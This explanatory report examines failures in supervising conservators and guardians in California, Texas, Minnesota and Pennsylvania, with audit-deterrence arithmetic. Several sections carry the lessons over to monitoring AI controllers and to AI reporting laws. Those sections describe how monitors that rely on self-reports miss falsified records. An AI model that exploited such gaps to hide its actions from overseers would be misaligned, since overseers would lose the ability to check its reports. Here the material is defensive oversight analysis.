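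CalMatters reported in April 2026 that the bureau had licensed her in 2011 and received its first complaint about her within months. It fined her several times for withholding records and for working with an expired licence. Around 2018, someone warned that she was moving money between clients' accounts. The bureau closed that complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. In June 2019, Vinyasi himself complained that she had not paid his rent. The bureau took no action against her at the time, and he eventually became homeless.

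Refusing to cooperate protected her, because the bureau could fine licensees who ignored its questions but could not revoke their licences for it until the legislature changed the law in 2023. The bureau did put her on probation at one point, but she kept diverting clients' money to her own accounts.

A victim reported the scheme to the Los Angeles police in 2022, and they later arrested Bogdanovich on charges of stealing $2.5 million. A court suspended her licence within weeks, but the suspension did not remove her from any of her appointments. In March 2024 a bureau investigator told the court that, according to the bureau's records, she was managing 24 open cases and $2.8 million from jail. The bureau revoked her licence four months after the arrest, and she kept control of Vinyasi's money for nearly ten months before resigning. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $160,000 from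 him and over $1 million from others, and received four years in jail.

The bureau's spokesperson, Monica Vargas, told CalMatters that the bureau must gather facts and evidence before it acts against a licence. This constraint is real because a licence is someone's livelihood and some complaints are false. But it does not explain why the bureau dropped a tip about money moving between clients' accounts over a missing telephone number. The bureau had the accused person's name and the power to ask for her records.

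### The bureau in April 2026, and what changed afterwards

When CalMatters published Vinyasi's story, the bureau had one employee to oversee nearly 900 licensees. Two other posts were vacant, and the bureau had lacked a chief since August 2024. It had received 174 complaints in 2025 and had revoked five licences since 2022. Serious discipline took more than two years on average. The bureau said it also had support from its parent, the Department of Consumer Affairs.

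In July 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Nicole Dragoo as chief. She had run licensing at the agency that oversees private colleges. Herman told CalMatters, "It's about time." The appointment still needed Senate confirmation.

Weeks after CalMatters sent the Ventura County court questions about the payments, the presiding judge moved Lund to family court, saying this was in the best interests of the court. Lund declined to comment. His successor, Gilbert Romero, told Friend in February that the rule against conflicts was very clear, but he had recently approved some of the couple's charges himself. He reopened those approvals on his own initiative nearly three weeks after the story appeared.

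Romero ruled that Friend had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her lawyer, and barred Esquibias from collecting fees in those cases. He told her to stop using either her husband or Townsgate. In a fourth case, he suspended her as trustee of a family trust that had paid the company $1.1 million. Friend told CalMatters that she had complied, but that it was wrong to apply a new judge's view to arrangements the court had already approved. She was considering how to contest the rulings.

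Her complaint has some merit, because she had asked permission at least some of the time and a judge had given it. But if earlier approvals are final, one lenient judge can bind the court for years. Romero could reopen only the approvals he had signed, so he could not revisit most of the $2.7 million.

### Why the monitors did not act

**The court relied on the fiduciary for its information.** The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary* (2026) that Gregory Oveross, a Los Angeles fiduciary, stole more than $6 million from five clients. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that he wrote himself 19 cheques, worth $670,000, from the accounts of a ward with dementia and left them out of his report to the court. After 2006, conservators had to list the number of every cheque, so that a gap in the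 sequence would expose a hidden one. According to CalMatters' *State prosecutors say an LA fiduciary stole millions from seniors* (2026), Oveross left the column for cheque numbers blank and the judge approved the account. A court spokesman said that an attorney checks each account for completeness and supporting documents, and that judges may not comment on pending cases.

The bureau likewise relies on its licensees' own reports. Each year they must declare whether they have resigned from a case or settled a complaint. Leyla Zabih did both in 2020, after a family objected to how she was spending an 83-year-old ward's money, but she answered "no" to both questions. Asked why, she told CalMatters, "I plead the Fifth", though she stood by the care she had given. The bureau says it investigates if it learns that a statement is inaccurate. It later cited Zabih for late statements and an expired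 licence, but not for the false answers.

**The court and the bureau were each reassured by the other's oversight.** The judge in Zabih's case knew about the resignation because she had approved the settlement. In it, the family promised not to report Zabih to the bureau, a promise the bureau's rules forbid. When Zabih broke the agreement, the family asked the judge to report her. The judge refused Zabih's request for more pay but crossed out the paragraph that would have sent the matter to the bureau.

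In the 2015 survey, most court investigators said they checked the bureau's website for any action against a fiduciary. A clean entry may mean only that no court has reported anything. Friend cited both the court's approvals and the yearly renewal of her licence as evidence of her good conduct. When CalMatters asked the bureau about Friend, it replied that the court was better placed to judge.

**Judges and professionals knew one another.** Esquibias told Romero that colleagues had celebrated his relationship with Friend in that courtroom, and that some had come to the wedding. A retired judge had signed the marriage licence. Esquibias's signature came first on a letter from a group of lawyers protesting against Lund's transfer. Baskin was the lawyer whose firm had represented Friend's wards, and his family trust lent her $1 million in 2018. He declined to discuss the loan, saying he had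 lent money to many people.

None of this proves a corrupt deal. Some familiarity is unavoidable because probate is a specialism, and a judge who has watched a conservator for ten years has useful knowledge of her, but he may also stop checking her work. In the 2005 series, the Los Angeles Times' *'Ruling Over Someone' Has Paid Off Handsomely* described Frumeh Labow, one of Southern California's most successful conservators, getting everything she asked for from a Los Angeles judge, including $25,140 in fees from a ward's account. "I got paid today," she said on her way out. Elsewhere in the state, ABC10's *The Price of Care* found the same lawyers, conservators and care providers working together in some cases. One Sacramento-area family business, run by a mother, son and daughter, controlled nearly $277 million of other people's assets.

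Outsiders cannot correct for this if they cannot see the file. The Seattle Times found that judges or court commissioners in Washington State had sealed the whole record in at least 398 guardianship cases since 1990, hundreds of them improperly. California also restricted public information in 2023, when the legislature barred the bureau, at its own request, from telling the public whether a fiduciary has family ties to the companies she hires.

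Friend's case does not show how much familiarity mattered, because a new judge and a newspaper story arrived within months of each other. Romero was sceptical before the story was published but reversed his own approvals only afterwards, so a new judge alone may not have been enough.

A California ward typically pays for both her own lawyer and the conservator's. Mary Jane Vind had made her disabled son Charles joint owner of her beach house. Her conservator, Friend, acting through the lawyer Esquibias, disputed Charles's claim to the house, arguing that he had not cared for his mother as he had promised. Vind's nephew, Thomas O'Neil, told the judge that the couple, Friend and Esquibias, had "a half-million dollar incentive" to win, because the proceeds could go on paying them. Vind's own lawyer also suspected that Charles had pressured her, so the challenge may have been justified, but Vind's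 money paid for the attempt to undo what she had signed. By the end of 2025 she had paid Friend $108,000 and Esquibias $65,000.

According to the bureau, Iris Hecker persuaded a 93-year-old with dementia to sign over control of her affairs, then billed the woman for time Hecker spent answering a police investigation into her own conduct. Hecker told CalMatters there was no impropriety and surrendered her licence at the end of 2024. Such costs discourage complaints, because relatives who object may use up the money they want to protect. Zabih's critics settled to avoid an expensive fight and had to agree to stay silent. Under AB 1194, a conservator generally can no longer charge the ward for a dispute that the conservator loses.

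**Legislators created duties without funding the staff to carry them out.** The courts' unfunded visits are the clearest example, but paying for the bureau out of licence fees causes a less obvious problem. The $371,000 it needed would have cost each of the 841 licensees active in 2022 about $440 a year. The bureau worried that a large fee increase would drive people out of the profession and so reduce its income again.

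The bureau's customer survey shows how such an agency can misread its own performance. Before 2019, about three-quarters of the 19 respondents had contacted the bureau to complain, and none said that staff had resolved the complaint. The bureau thought that people probably misunderstood its powers. Staff then accidentally removed the survey link from the website and did not restore it until 2021. In the next round, fewer than a quarter of the 17 respondents had come with a complaint, and many were applying for or renewing a licence. Among those who answered, 81% said they had received a timely reply, and the bureau called the results generally positive.

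### What to look for when someone monitors an AI controller

The earlier example of a state agency that uses software to set home-care hours shows how a gap in oversight can arise. The contractor that wrote the software tests whether it follows the agency's rules. The agency's auditors check that the contractor delivered its test reports, and appeal judges assume that the auditors have looked at the results. All three can do their jobs without anyone comparing a sample of decisions with the people they affect. Asking each monitor what it examined itself in the past year, and what it took on trust from another, can reveal such a gap. Anything they all took on trust is in the same position as Friend's payments. The monitors also need a duty to pass on bad findings, with no clause that suspends it until money arrives.

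Funding deserves the same scrutiny. A law that requires yearly inspections of AI systems means little until we know how many inspectors there are and how many systems each must cover. Who pays them also matters. A regulator funded by fees from the companies it licenses may hesitate to raise the fees or to lose a large payer. Outside testers chosen and paid by a developer have a reason to keep that developer happy. Money from the people affected is no better when the controller can spend it on defending itself, as Vind's conservator could.

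Familiarity will be hard to avoid, because the people who understand a complicated AI system well enough to test it will often have worked with those who built it. An outsider can still ask how long the same reviewer has approved the same controller, whether the two have financial ties, and whether anyone else can see the reasons for an approval. It also matters whether a reviewer can reopen a predecessor's approvals. Romero could reopen only his own, and a new reviewer of an AI system with the same limit would have to leave in place every permission a predecessor had granted too easily.

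## What do overseers' own reports reveal?

Oversight of a guardian begins with documents the guardian writes himself. The Texas State Auditor's Office, in *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024), describes them as a primary means of checking whether guardians are meeting their duty to care for wards. They can expose a guardian who is careless or who openly reports something he should not have done. But a guardian who lies in them may go undetected until someone compares them with a record he did not write.

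### What each document can show

In Texas, a guardian who manages money must file an inventory within thirty days of taking up the post, and an annual account after that. A guardian who makes personal decisions files a yearly report on the ward's well-being.

The inventory probably matters most for money, because every later account starts from it. Suppose Paul Dahl leaves his mother Ruth's $30,000 savings certificate off the inventory. His annual accounts will all balance without it, and he will never have to explain in them where it went. Someone would have to find evidence of the certificate in another record, such as the interest reported on Ruth's last tax return before the guardianship, to notice that it was missing.

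An annual account shows whether the opening balance, plus income, minus spending, equals the closing balance. That check catches mistakes, but not a false label on a payment. The well-being report is weaker evidence, because the guardian is describing his own work and the ward may be unable to contradict him. A guardian who never visits can report every year that the ward is comfortable.

A court can't easily notice that a document is missing unless it knows who owes one. The Texas auditors sampled 55 active guardianships and found that nine were not in the state's register. Staff at the Office of Court Administration, the state agency that supports Texas courts, had found such gaps in their own reviews but had not reported them to the courts. They agreed to start reporting them by September 2024.

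Courts can also excuse a guardian from filing accounts. Before 2011, some Minnesota counties let conservators ask for a waiver for amounts under $3,000, or even under $10,000, according to *MyMNConservator (MMC)*, the Minnesota Judicial Branch's description of its accounting software. The Branch concluded that frequent waivers had hidden how poorly many conservators understood their duties.

### The same theft in two kinds of account

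Suppose Ruth's court accepted a one-page summary from Paul without bank statements. A home-care agency charges Ruth $2,600 a month, and Paul also transfers $1,500 a month from her money to himself. In the summary, he combines both amounts under "care services".

| Ruth's year in summary | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings at the start | $240,000 |
| Pensions | +$34,800 |
| Care services | −$49,200 |
| Property tax, insurance and utilities | −$9,600 |
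| Food and household | −$7,200 |
| Conservator's approved fees | −$3,000 |
| Savings at the end | $205,800 |

Paul stole $18,000 of the $49,200 he reported as care expenses. Yet the arithmetic is correct, and $49,200 is not an unusual amount for the care of an 81-year-old with dementia. Even if a clerk called the bank, the closing balance would match the one Paul reported.

Now suppose the court requires Paul to list every transaction and attach the bank statements. He must split the $18,000 into twelve entries, each with a date and a payee. If he names himself as the payee, anyone who reads the list will see it, and if he names the agency, the entries won't match the bank statements.

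| Date | Paul's entry | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Care services, home-care agency, $2,600 | Cheque to home-care agency, $2,600 |
| 5 March | Care services, home-care agency, $1,500 | Transfer to P. Dahl, $1,500 |

Paul could still get round this by altering the statements before he files them, unless the bank sends them straight to the court. He could also register a business with a name like a care company's and pay that, and then his entries and the statements would agree. Angelique Friend's payments to her husband's company in Ventura County would have passed the same test, because they were real payments to a real provider. To question payments like these, a monitor needs another source of information, such as the company's ownership records, the carers' timesheets, or Ruth's memory of who came to the house.

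### What Texas found in 7,590 files

Texas has gone further than most states in checking whether guardians file at all. Since 2019 a team from the state's Office of Court Administration, now 19 people, has gone from county to county, reading every guardianship file and sending its findings to the judge and the clerk. It has completed a first review in 249 of the state's 254 counties. The office's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 gives results for first visits and for return visits to counties that had done badly.

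| Fiscal 2025 | First reviews | Follow-up reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 913 | 6,677 | 7,590 |
| Files the team recommended closing | 205 | 2,716 | 2,921 |
| Active cases | 708 | 3,961 | 4,669 |
| Active cases out of compliance | 176 (25%) | 1,393 (35%) | 1,569 (34%) |
| Wards found to have died | 28 | 446 | 474 |

The 1,569 cases are 34% of the active cases but 21% of all 7,590 files. The Office's summary is easy to misread because it gives the 34% directly after the total number of files. Neither percentage represents Texas as a whole, because most of the files came from counties with poor records.

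The Office also reports that 23% of cases lacked annual reports, 40% lacked annual accounts and 41% lacked inventories. The last two figures are presumably shares of the guardianships that involve money, since only those require an inventory or an account. They cannot be shares of all active cases, because then at least 41% of those cases would have been out of compliance.

The 474 deaths show how little attention some files had received. A court that reads a report every year should learn of a ward's death within about a year, but these files were still open when the reviewers arrived. That means nobody had settled the final accounts, which are the last chance to ask what became of the wards' money, though an open file is not evidence of theft.

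In its first reviews of 913 files, the Office lists nine concerns about a ward's well-being and no cases of suspected fraud, exploitation or abuse. Some of the guardians may still have been dishonest. Reviewers reading a court file can see a missing account, a bond waived by a judge, or an odd expense that a guardian declared, but not an asset he left off the inventory or a bruise he left out of his report. In the 43% of first-reviewed cases where the account was missing, they had no spending to examine.

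Finding false accounts takes a different kind of work, such as in-depth financial reviews. Texas law requires the Office to audit guardians' accounts, and the Office had developed tools for these reviews. But the state auditors found that it had carried out only one between the programme's start and May 2024. It plans to do more in fiscal 2026, starting with high-risk estates.

Reading files can still help find abuse. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, the same programme reported 387 cases to the courts because of possible abuse, fraud, exploitation or other concerns about a ward's well-being. These were suspicions, and the Office had not followed up with any county to learn what the courts did about them.

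### Did the worst counties improve?

After the state auditors criticised the Office for never going back to counties, it returned to 22 of them in fiscal 2025. It reports that their compliance scores rose by 11% on average, and calls this "statistically and operationally significant progress". It does not say whether the rise was 11 percentage points or 11% of the earlier score, and it reports no statistical test.

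A bigger problem is that the Office chose these counties because they had done worst the first time. A group chosen that way tends to look better at the next measurement even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose forty counties each leave about 35% of cases out of compliance in the long run, but the figure may be up to ten points higher or lower in any one year, for example because a clerk falls ill or many reports fall due just before the reviewers arrive. The ten counties with the worst results in one year might average 43%. When the reviewers return, those ten will average about 35%, an eight-point improvement, even though no county has changed how it handles cases.

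It is unclear how much of the Texas gain regression to the mean explains. The Office ranked counties first by the number of cases needing immediate attention, then by the number of other special cases, and then by the share out of compliance. This should weaken the effect on compliance scores, since a county could make the list without an unusually bad score. But after the reported gain, the follow-up counties still had 35% of active cases out of compliance, close to the 33% that the programme had found across the counties it reviewed in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Either regression to the mean or a programme that worked would bring the worst counties to roughly the ordinary level.

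The Office has better evidence from the individual cases it had marked for urgent action. When it returned, 52% of the cases needing immediate attention and 49% of the special cases had been resolved. Year-to-year swings in a county's score do not explain why a particular problem has gone away, although a ward's death might. The gains were also uneven. In the ten counties that improved most, cases out of compliance fell by 533, from 1,198 to 665, and one county accounted for 237 of that drop.

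The Office could test the effect of its reviews by revisiting a few counties chosen at random from those that were not among the worst. Regression to the mean gives no reason to expect those counties to improve, so if they had, something real would have changed, though the cause might be a statewide trend rather than the reviews.

The report's most favorable figure, that counties had carried out 94% of recommended closures, is based on what five counties reported about themselves. The Office had asked seven counties what they had done in the 180 days after their first review, and two did not answer. Closing the file of someone who has died is also much easier than getting an account from a guardian who has stopped filing. When the Office's staff returned to the 22 follow-up counties, they recommended closing 41% of the files they read. Some of those cases will have ended since the first visit,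 and the 22 counties were not the same as the seven, but the contrast is a reason to treat a court's report on itself with the same caution as a guardian's.

### Minnesota's list of every transaction

Texas began developing an online system for guardians' reports in 2016. By November 2023, part of it worked in one county. The Office then gave up on building the system in-house, and in fiscal 2025 it was still drawing up requirements for an outside supplier.

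Minnesota had made online accounts compulsory years earlier. Before then, court staff in some counties checked receipts, while those in others only used an adding machine to check the totals. In August 2010 the state's Judicial Council ordered every newly appointed conservator to use software that one county had developed, and extended this to all accounts filed after 1 January 2011. A replacement, MyMNConservator, went live in April 2014, and the outside developer charged $335,450 for it.

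The conservator first enters the inventory. The software carries each asset forward into every annual account until the court discharges him, so an item cannot simply disappear between years. During the year he enters each receipt and payment separately under a fixed set of categories, and the software shows a running balance that he can compare with the bank's. He can upload the statements as supporting documents.

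When he submits the account, the software runs 27 automatic checks. Some apply to the whole account, such as a check for large changes in income or spending from one year to the next, and others flag a single line. If an audit is due, the account then goes to the state's central auditors. Otherwise it goes to court staff, who review the flagged items and compare the balances with the statements. The courts keep the exact triggers confidential, which makes sense because a thief who knew the limits could stay below them.

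A check for sudden changes would probably miss Paul, who took the same $1,500 every month from the start. A person could still catch him using the bank statement, but only by comparing the payees as well as the balances. The conservator also supplies nearly everything the software examines. Professionals often import transactions from their own accounting programs, which makes the list no more independent than if they had typed it.

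The Minnesota Judicial Branch itself assessed the system a year after launch and reported mostly on efficiency. Exporting accounts to a spreadsheet cut the average audit from 10.13 hours to 7.97. The automatic checks gave court staff "some benefit", and the Branch expected them to improve as data built up. In some courts the work took longer because staff had not previously been reviewing accounts at all. Getting those courts to review accounts was arguably the software's clearest early achievement. The assessment does not establish whether conservators stole less or whether courts caught more theft.

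### Pennsylvania's alerts from other courtrooms

Pennsylvania has added a source of information that does not depend on the guardian. Guardians file inventories and annual reports online through its Guardianship Tracking System, which has been available in every county since 31 December 2018, according to Adams County. In *Pennsylvania's Court Technology Receives National Recognition* (2019), the Pennsylvania courts credited the system with flagging possible problems immediately and preventing an unsuitable guardian from moving to another county and starting again. At that stage, though, the courts often had to rely on guardians to disclose criminal trouble in their annual filings.

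The Office of Elder Justice in the Courts (2026), the state court office that works on guardianship, lists many recent improvements to the system. The most important here is software that automatically compares guardians' details with the records of two court case systems, one for the local magisterial courts and one for the county courts above them. If a guardian appears in a criminal, civil or landlord-tenant case, the court supervising the guardianship gets an alert almost immediately. The office reviews every alert and works with the county on what to do next.

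The Pennsylvania Judicial System (2026) reported in its July newsletter that the matching had identified hundreds of guardians involved in court matters, and that in several cases courts quickly intervened and appointed a successor. The courts were describing their own project, which had just won an award, and they gave no count of guardians checked, false matches or removals. The guardians identified were not necessarily abusers, since a guardian could set off an alert by suing a tenant for unpaid rent or being sued by a neighbour over a fence.

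The match would also miss a conviction in New Jersey or in a federal court, because neither case system includes those, and no database can flag a thief whom nobody has accused. Still, the alert reaches the judge whether or not the guardian wants it to, which an annual report can't guarantee.

On 2 December 2026 the state's Department of Aging and the courts announced a joint programme to start in 2027. *The Truth About Training* (Kornicki, 2026) describes plans for training, conferences, public workshops and a statewide team from several professions. The elder justice office will become the contact point when protective services has concerns about a guardian. Marian Kornicki, who campaigns for people harmed by guardianship, considers this a weak response. She argues that a guardian facing criminal charges should be removed, his accounts audited and his other wards found.

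She goes too far in treating the alerts as proof that the courts had "found the abuse". But she is right that the announcement omits the most important facts, such as how many wards the flagged guardians had and what happened to them. The contact point may be more useful than the workshops, because it gives protective services staff a named office to warn.

### What AI developers must report

Three laws now set reporting duties for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. All three rely heavily on the developer's own account and mostly cover disasters.

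California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from their internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state has at least one source besides the company.

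New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators.

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models that are not among the most powerful. Providers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, including serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination.

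| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duties on catastrophic or systemic risk | Duties on the treatment of people decided for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | None specific |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | None specific |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Model evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | Indirect, through incidents that harm health or breach fundamental rights |

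Suppose a developer's shopping assistant steers five million people towards a seller that pays the developer a commission, and each overpays by $30 a year, a total of $150 million a year. Neither state law would require a report, because nothing catastrophic has happened. The EU incident rule probably would not apply either, unless the steering also broke a law protecting fundamental rights. Consumer protection law may forbid the practice, but a regulator would have to find out about it before acting.

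The three laws also cover only one kind of AI controller. Neither a daughter who sets up an assistant for her father nor a state agency that uses software to set home-care hours files anything under them. The EU has separate rules, which take effect later, for "high-risk" systems, including software that decides who qualifies for public benefits. Those rules require automatic logs and are much closer to what a court asks of a conservator.

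### An inventory, a transaction record and a data match for an AI

An inventory for an AI would list what it controls on the first day and how things stood before it began. For the father's assistant, the inventory would cover the accounts it can pay from, its spending limit, his existing bills and prescriptions, who can change the settings, and any commission the company earns on what the assistant buys. For the agency, it would record how many hours of care each of the 10,000 disabled people received before the software arrived. Without that baseline, nobody could later tell whose care the software had cut, just as nobody would notice the loss of a savings certificate that was never on Ruth's list.

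A transaction record would have one entry for each decision, with the date, the information the AI used, the version of the rules in force and the result. It would also list each change a controller made to the settings. A yearly statement that the agency "adjusted hours in line with assessed need" is the equivalent of Paul's line for care services. Where possible, the entries should come from whatever carries out the action. If the assistant pays a bill, the bank's record is better evidence than the assistant's description of the payment, just as a bank statement is better evidence than Paul's list.

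An independent data match would compare those entries with records the controller does not keep. A regulator investigating the shopping assistant could ask sellers what commission they had paid and check whether the assistant favored those that paid more. For home care, a state could copy Pennsylvania and alert a reviewer whenever someone whose care hours have recently fallen is hospitalized.

One hospital admission would prove little, just as one landlord-tenant case would, so the reviewer would also need the overall rates. Say the software cuts the hours of 2,000 people and leaves the other 8,000 alone, and 8% of each group enters hospital within three months. The equal rates should not reassure the reviewer, because if the software is cutting the hours of people who need less help, that group ought to be healthier than the rest and go into hospital less often.

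These records would be intrusive, since a full log of what an assistant did for a man with dementia would reveal his medicines, his callers and his debts. The log could stay with him or someone he trusts, and a reviewer could open a random sample or the entries a match had flagged. Ruth has less privacy, since her conservator's account goes to the court every year.

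## How often should overseers be audited, and by whom?

A monitor can expose a false account by comparing it with records the overseer did not write, but few courts have the staff to do this for every account every year. The National Center for State Courts distinguishes three levels of checking. In a review, court staff check whether a conservator filed documents on time. An examination is a quick look at whether the documents seem complete and reasonable. In an audit, a trained accountant reconciles the account with bank statements, invoices and other third-party papers. Paul Dahl's $1,500 a month would pass a review and probably an examination. Ruth's protection therefore depends on how often somebody audits her money and whether that person has a reason to overlook problems.

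### When does stealing stop paying?

Suppose a conservator can take an amount G from his ward. A monitor audits his account with probability p, and an audit uncovers the theft with probability d. If the audit catches him, he repays G and pays a penalty F on top. Theft does not pay when his expected loss is at least as large as his gain:

p × d × (G + F) ≥ G

Suppose a guardian can steal $40,000, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting the theft, and a guardian who is caught must repay the money and pay a penalty. If the monitor audits every account every year, a $10,000 penalty is enough to cancel the expected gain, because 0.8 × ($40,000 + $10,000) = $40,000. If the monitor audits one account in four, and nobody can predict which, the penalty must be $160,000, sixteen times as large, because 0.25 × 0.8 × ($40,000 + $160,000) = $40,000.

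If a court orders repayment but no penalty, the condition holds only if p × d equals 1, meaning that an audit is certain to happen and never misses anything. A thief can use the money without paying interest until he is caught, and he keeps it if he never is.

The formula describes a person who works out the odds, but much of the harm in guardianship comes from people who don't. A daughter may mix her mother's money with her own because nobody told her not to, and a guardian may never visit. A penalty can't deter a mistake that someone doesn't know he is making, and it does little to deter someone acting on a compulsion. The National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation* includes a Minnesota professional guardian who stole $120,000 to pay for a gambling addiction.

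The penalty must also be collectable. A conservator who has spent the $40,000 may not have another $10,000, let alone $160,000. A bond helps the ward, since the surety pays her, but it deters the conservator only as far as the surety can recover the money from him. Removal and prison don't depend on his ability to pay, though a professional with forty wards loses far more by being removed than a son with one.

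### How long does a theft run?

Audits also limit the thefts they fail to deter. If they come every T years and a theft starts at a random moment, the next audit is T/2 years away on average. Each audit misses the theft with probability 1 − d, and each miss adds another T years. The expected number of misses is (1 − d)/d, so the average delay before discovery is

T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

When d is 0.8, the delay is 0.75 years with yearly audits and 3 years with audits every four years. The table uses both formulas, and its last column shows what Paul would have taken by the time of discovery.

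| One audit every | Penalty needed to deter a $40,000 theft | Average delay before discovery | Paul's takings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | $10,000 | 9 months | $13,500 |
| 2 years | $60,000 | 18 months | $27,000 |
| 4 years | $160,000 | 3 years | $54,000 |
| 10 years | $460,000 | 7½ years | $135,000 |

The formula probably underestimates the delays for a careful thief, because it assumes that each audit has an independent 80% chance of catching him. If Paul pays a sham company whose name sounds like a care agency's, and the auditor accepts its invoices once, she will probably accept them again.

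### Fixed, random and risk-based schedules

In every row of the table except the first, no single audit schedule gives both the penalty and the delay shown. The penalty is calculated for audits in years the conservator can't predict, and the delay for evenly spaced audits, which are predictable.

If an auditor works on a fixed four-year cycle and examines only the latest account, the chance of an audit is 100% in one year and zero in the next three. No penalty can deter theft in a year that nobody will examine. The auditor can partly fix this by also examining the years in between, though this takes more time.

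Auditing a random quarter of the accounts each year means that guardians can't know which years they will be safe from an audit, but some accounts then go a long time without one. The average delay in discovering a continuing theft rises from 3 years to 4.5, and about one such theft in nine would go undiscovered for ten years. A sensible compromise is to set a maximum interval between audits and add some surprise audits within it.

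A monitor can also aim audits at the accounts that look riskiest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts hide a theft, staff can audit 250 accounts a year, and an audit uncovers 80% of the thefts it reaches. Random audits would reach about 12 thefts and uncover about 10. If the 250 riskiest accounts contain 30 of the thefts, auditing those would uncover 24. But the 20 thieves whose accounts look ordinary would never be audited.

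Auditors can choose some accounts at random and still find almost as many thefts. Suppose they have been auditing the 200 riskiest accounts, which contain 28 thefts. If they instead audited 150 of those and 50 of the other 800, all picked at random, they would find between 23 and 24 thefts on average, and every thief would run some risk of being caught. The random audits would also give an idea of how much theft the risk indicators were missing.

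Good indicators are harder to get than this example suggests. The National Center for State Courts found that courts had based their warning signs on anecdote, and that signs such as unpaid bills and cash withdrawals often indicate bad bookkeeping rather than exploitation. Its researchers then analysed a year of Minnesota's audit results and derived ten indicators that predicted which accounts would get the worst grade. According to Boyko's *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Minnesota planned to test them for a year. Indicators derived from past audits are likely to find more of the problems that auditors already know how to detect.

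### What Minnesota's auditors found

Hubert (2012) reported in *Protecting the Assets of Our Most Vulnerable in Minnesota* that the state still had no uniform way of auditing conservators. In 2006, Ramsey County's own audits had found discrepancies in a professional conservator's accounts, and the county had sought her discharge, but courts elsewhere had no reliable way of learning about it. The state attorney general's office later charged her with taking nearly $69,000 from ten vulnerable adults.

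That year the state's courts set up a central team, the Conservator Account Auditing Program. Cate Boyko, its manager, told the Senate that it had ten auditors, three of them part-time. They gave priority to a conservator's first annual account, partly so that no judge would approve an account before an auditor had seen it, and partly so that the conservator would learn early what evidence the court expected. Early audits can also correct honest mistakes, which penalties don't deter.

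Minnesota's audit team at first audited conservators' first accounts above $3,000, larger accounts every four years, and anything a court referred. In 2018 the Minnesota Judicial Branch extended the first audit to accounts of any size (*New program will increase audit frequency for conservator-managed accounts*, 2018). Later accounts above $10,000 are still audited every four years. A second team, the Conservator Account Review Program, checks the smaller accounts and the years between audits, and refers suspicious accounts to the auditors. Boyko, Holt and colleagues explain in *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (2019) that these reviewers compare each account with financial statements. A conservator who steals can therefore no longer expect three years in four to go unchecked, though the reviewers look less closely than the auditors do.

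Auditing every conservator every year would be expensive, but perhaps less so than courts assume. Minnesota's conservators filed 5,575 accounts in 2015, covering $909 million in assets. An audit took eight hours on average, so auditing every account that year would have taken about 44,600 hours, or roughly 28 auditors working 1,600 hours each. At $50 an hour, the average audit would cost $400, while the average account held about $163,000.

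By July 2015 auditors had found serious problems in nearly 14% of the cases they audited, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota’s conservator auditing program earns national award, recognition* (2015). These were possible losses, improper loans or spending, and cases where the conservator had mixed the ward's money with his own. Boyko reported that in the first ten months of 2016, auditors found no problem in 17% of accounts, minor errors in 48%, several accounting problems but no sign of loss in 23%, and a concern of loss, the worst grade, in 12%.

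Some worrying accounts have an innocent explanation, and courts had referred some of the cases because they already looked suspicious, so neither 14% nor 12% is a rate of theft. The small fall between the two figures may mean nothing. The more striking finding is that only about one account in six was clean, which suggests that most conservators needed some correction even when nobody had lost money.

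Auditors could hardly have made some of these findings by reading a court file. They discovered investment accounts that conservators had left off their inventories, invoices they had forged, and paperwork for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. An elderly nursing-home resident's money had been spent at nail salons and women's clothing stores, though he was a man. Another resident had supposedly needed a Ford pickup truck with high-end accessories, but had no driving licence.

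Conservators often repaid money after receiving a letter about an audit. Audits evidently worry some people who have already taken money, but that is weak evidence about how many people they deter from stealing in the first place. Minnesota's judges told the Star Tribune only that they hoped audits would deter theft.

The programme also covers only money. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor found in April 2025 that the courts took a largely reactive approach to guardians' personal decisions, relying on wards and other outsiders to report problems. A ward's finances can therefore be audited while nobody routinely checks whether her guardian visits. The Office recommended systematic reviews. The Judicial Branch agreed with many of the findings but replied that some of this work was not the courts' responsibility unless the legislature said so, and that some would need more money.

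### What judges did with the findings

An auditor in Minnesota can recommend repayment or removal, but only a judge can order either. In *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota*, Uekert, Pogach and colleagues (2018) tracked 139 cases with the worst audit grade through court, where 61 judges handled them. Of these cases, 31 met the researchers' broad definition of exploitation.

| Outcome | Cases |
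|---|---|
| Exploitation, by the researchers' definition | 31 |
| No finding of loss, and the ward died before the hearing or soon after | 22 |
| Ward still alive, but the court never scheduled a hearing | 11 |
| No documented loss or repayment, for other reasons | 75 |

Judges acted in 28 of the 31 cases. They removed 20 conservators. Eighteen cases led to repayment, 14 by court order and 4 by settlement. The repayments ordered or agreed came to $555,952, and wards had received 61% of that when the researchers collected their data. Bonds covered about half of the total, although only 14 of the 31 conservators had one.

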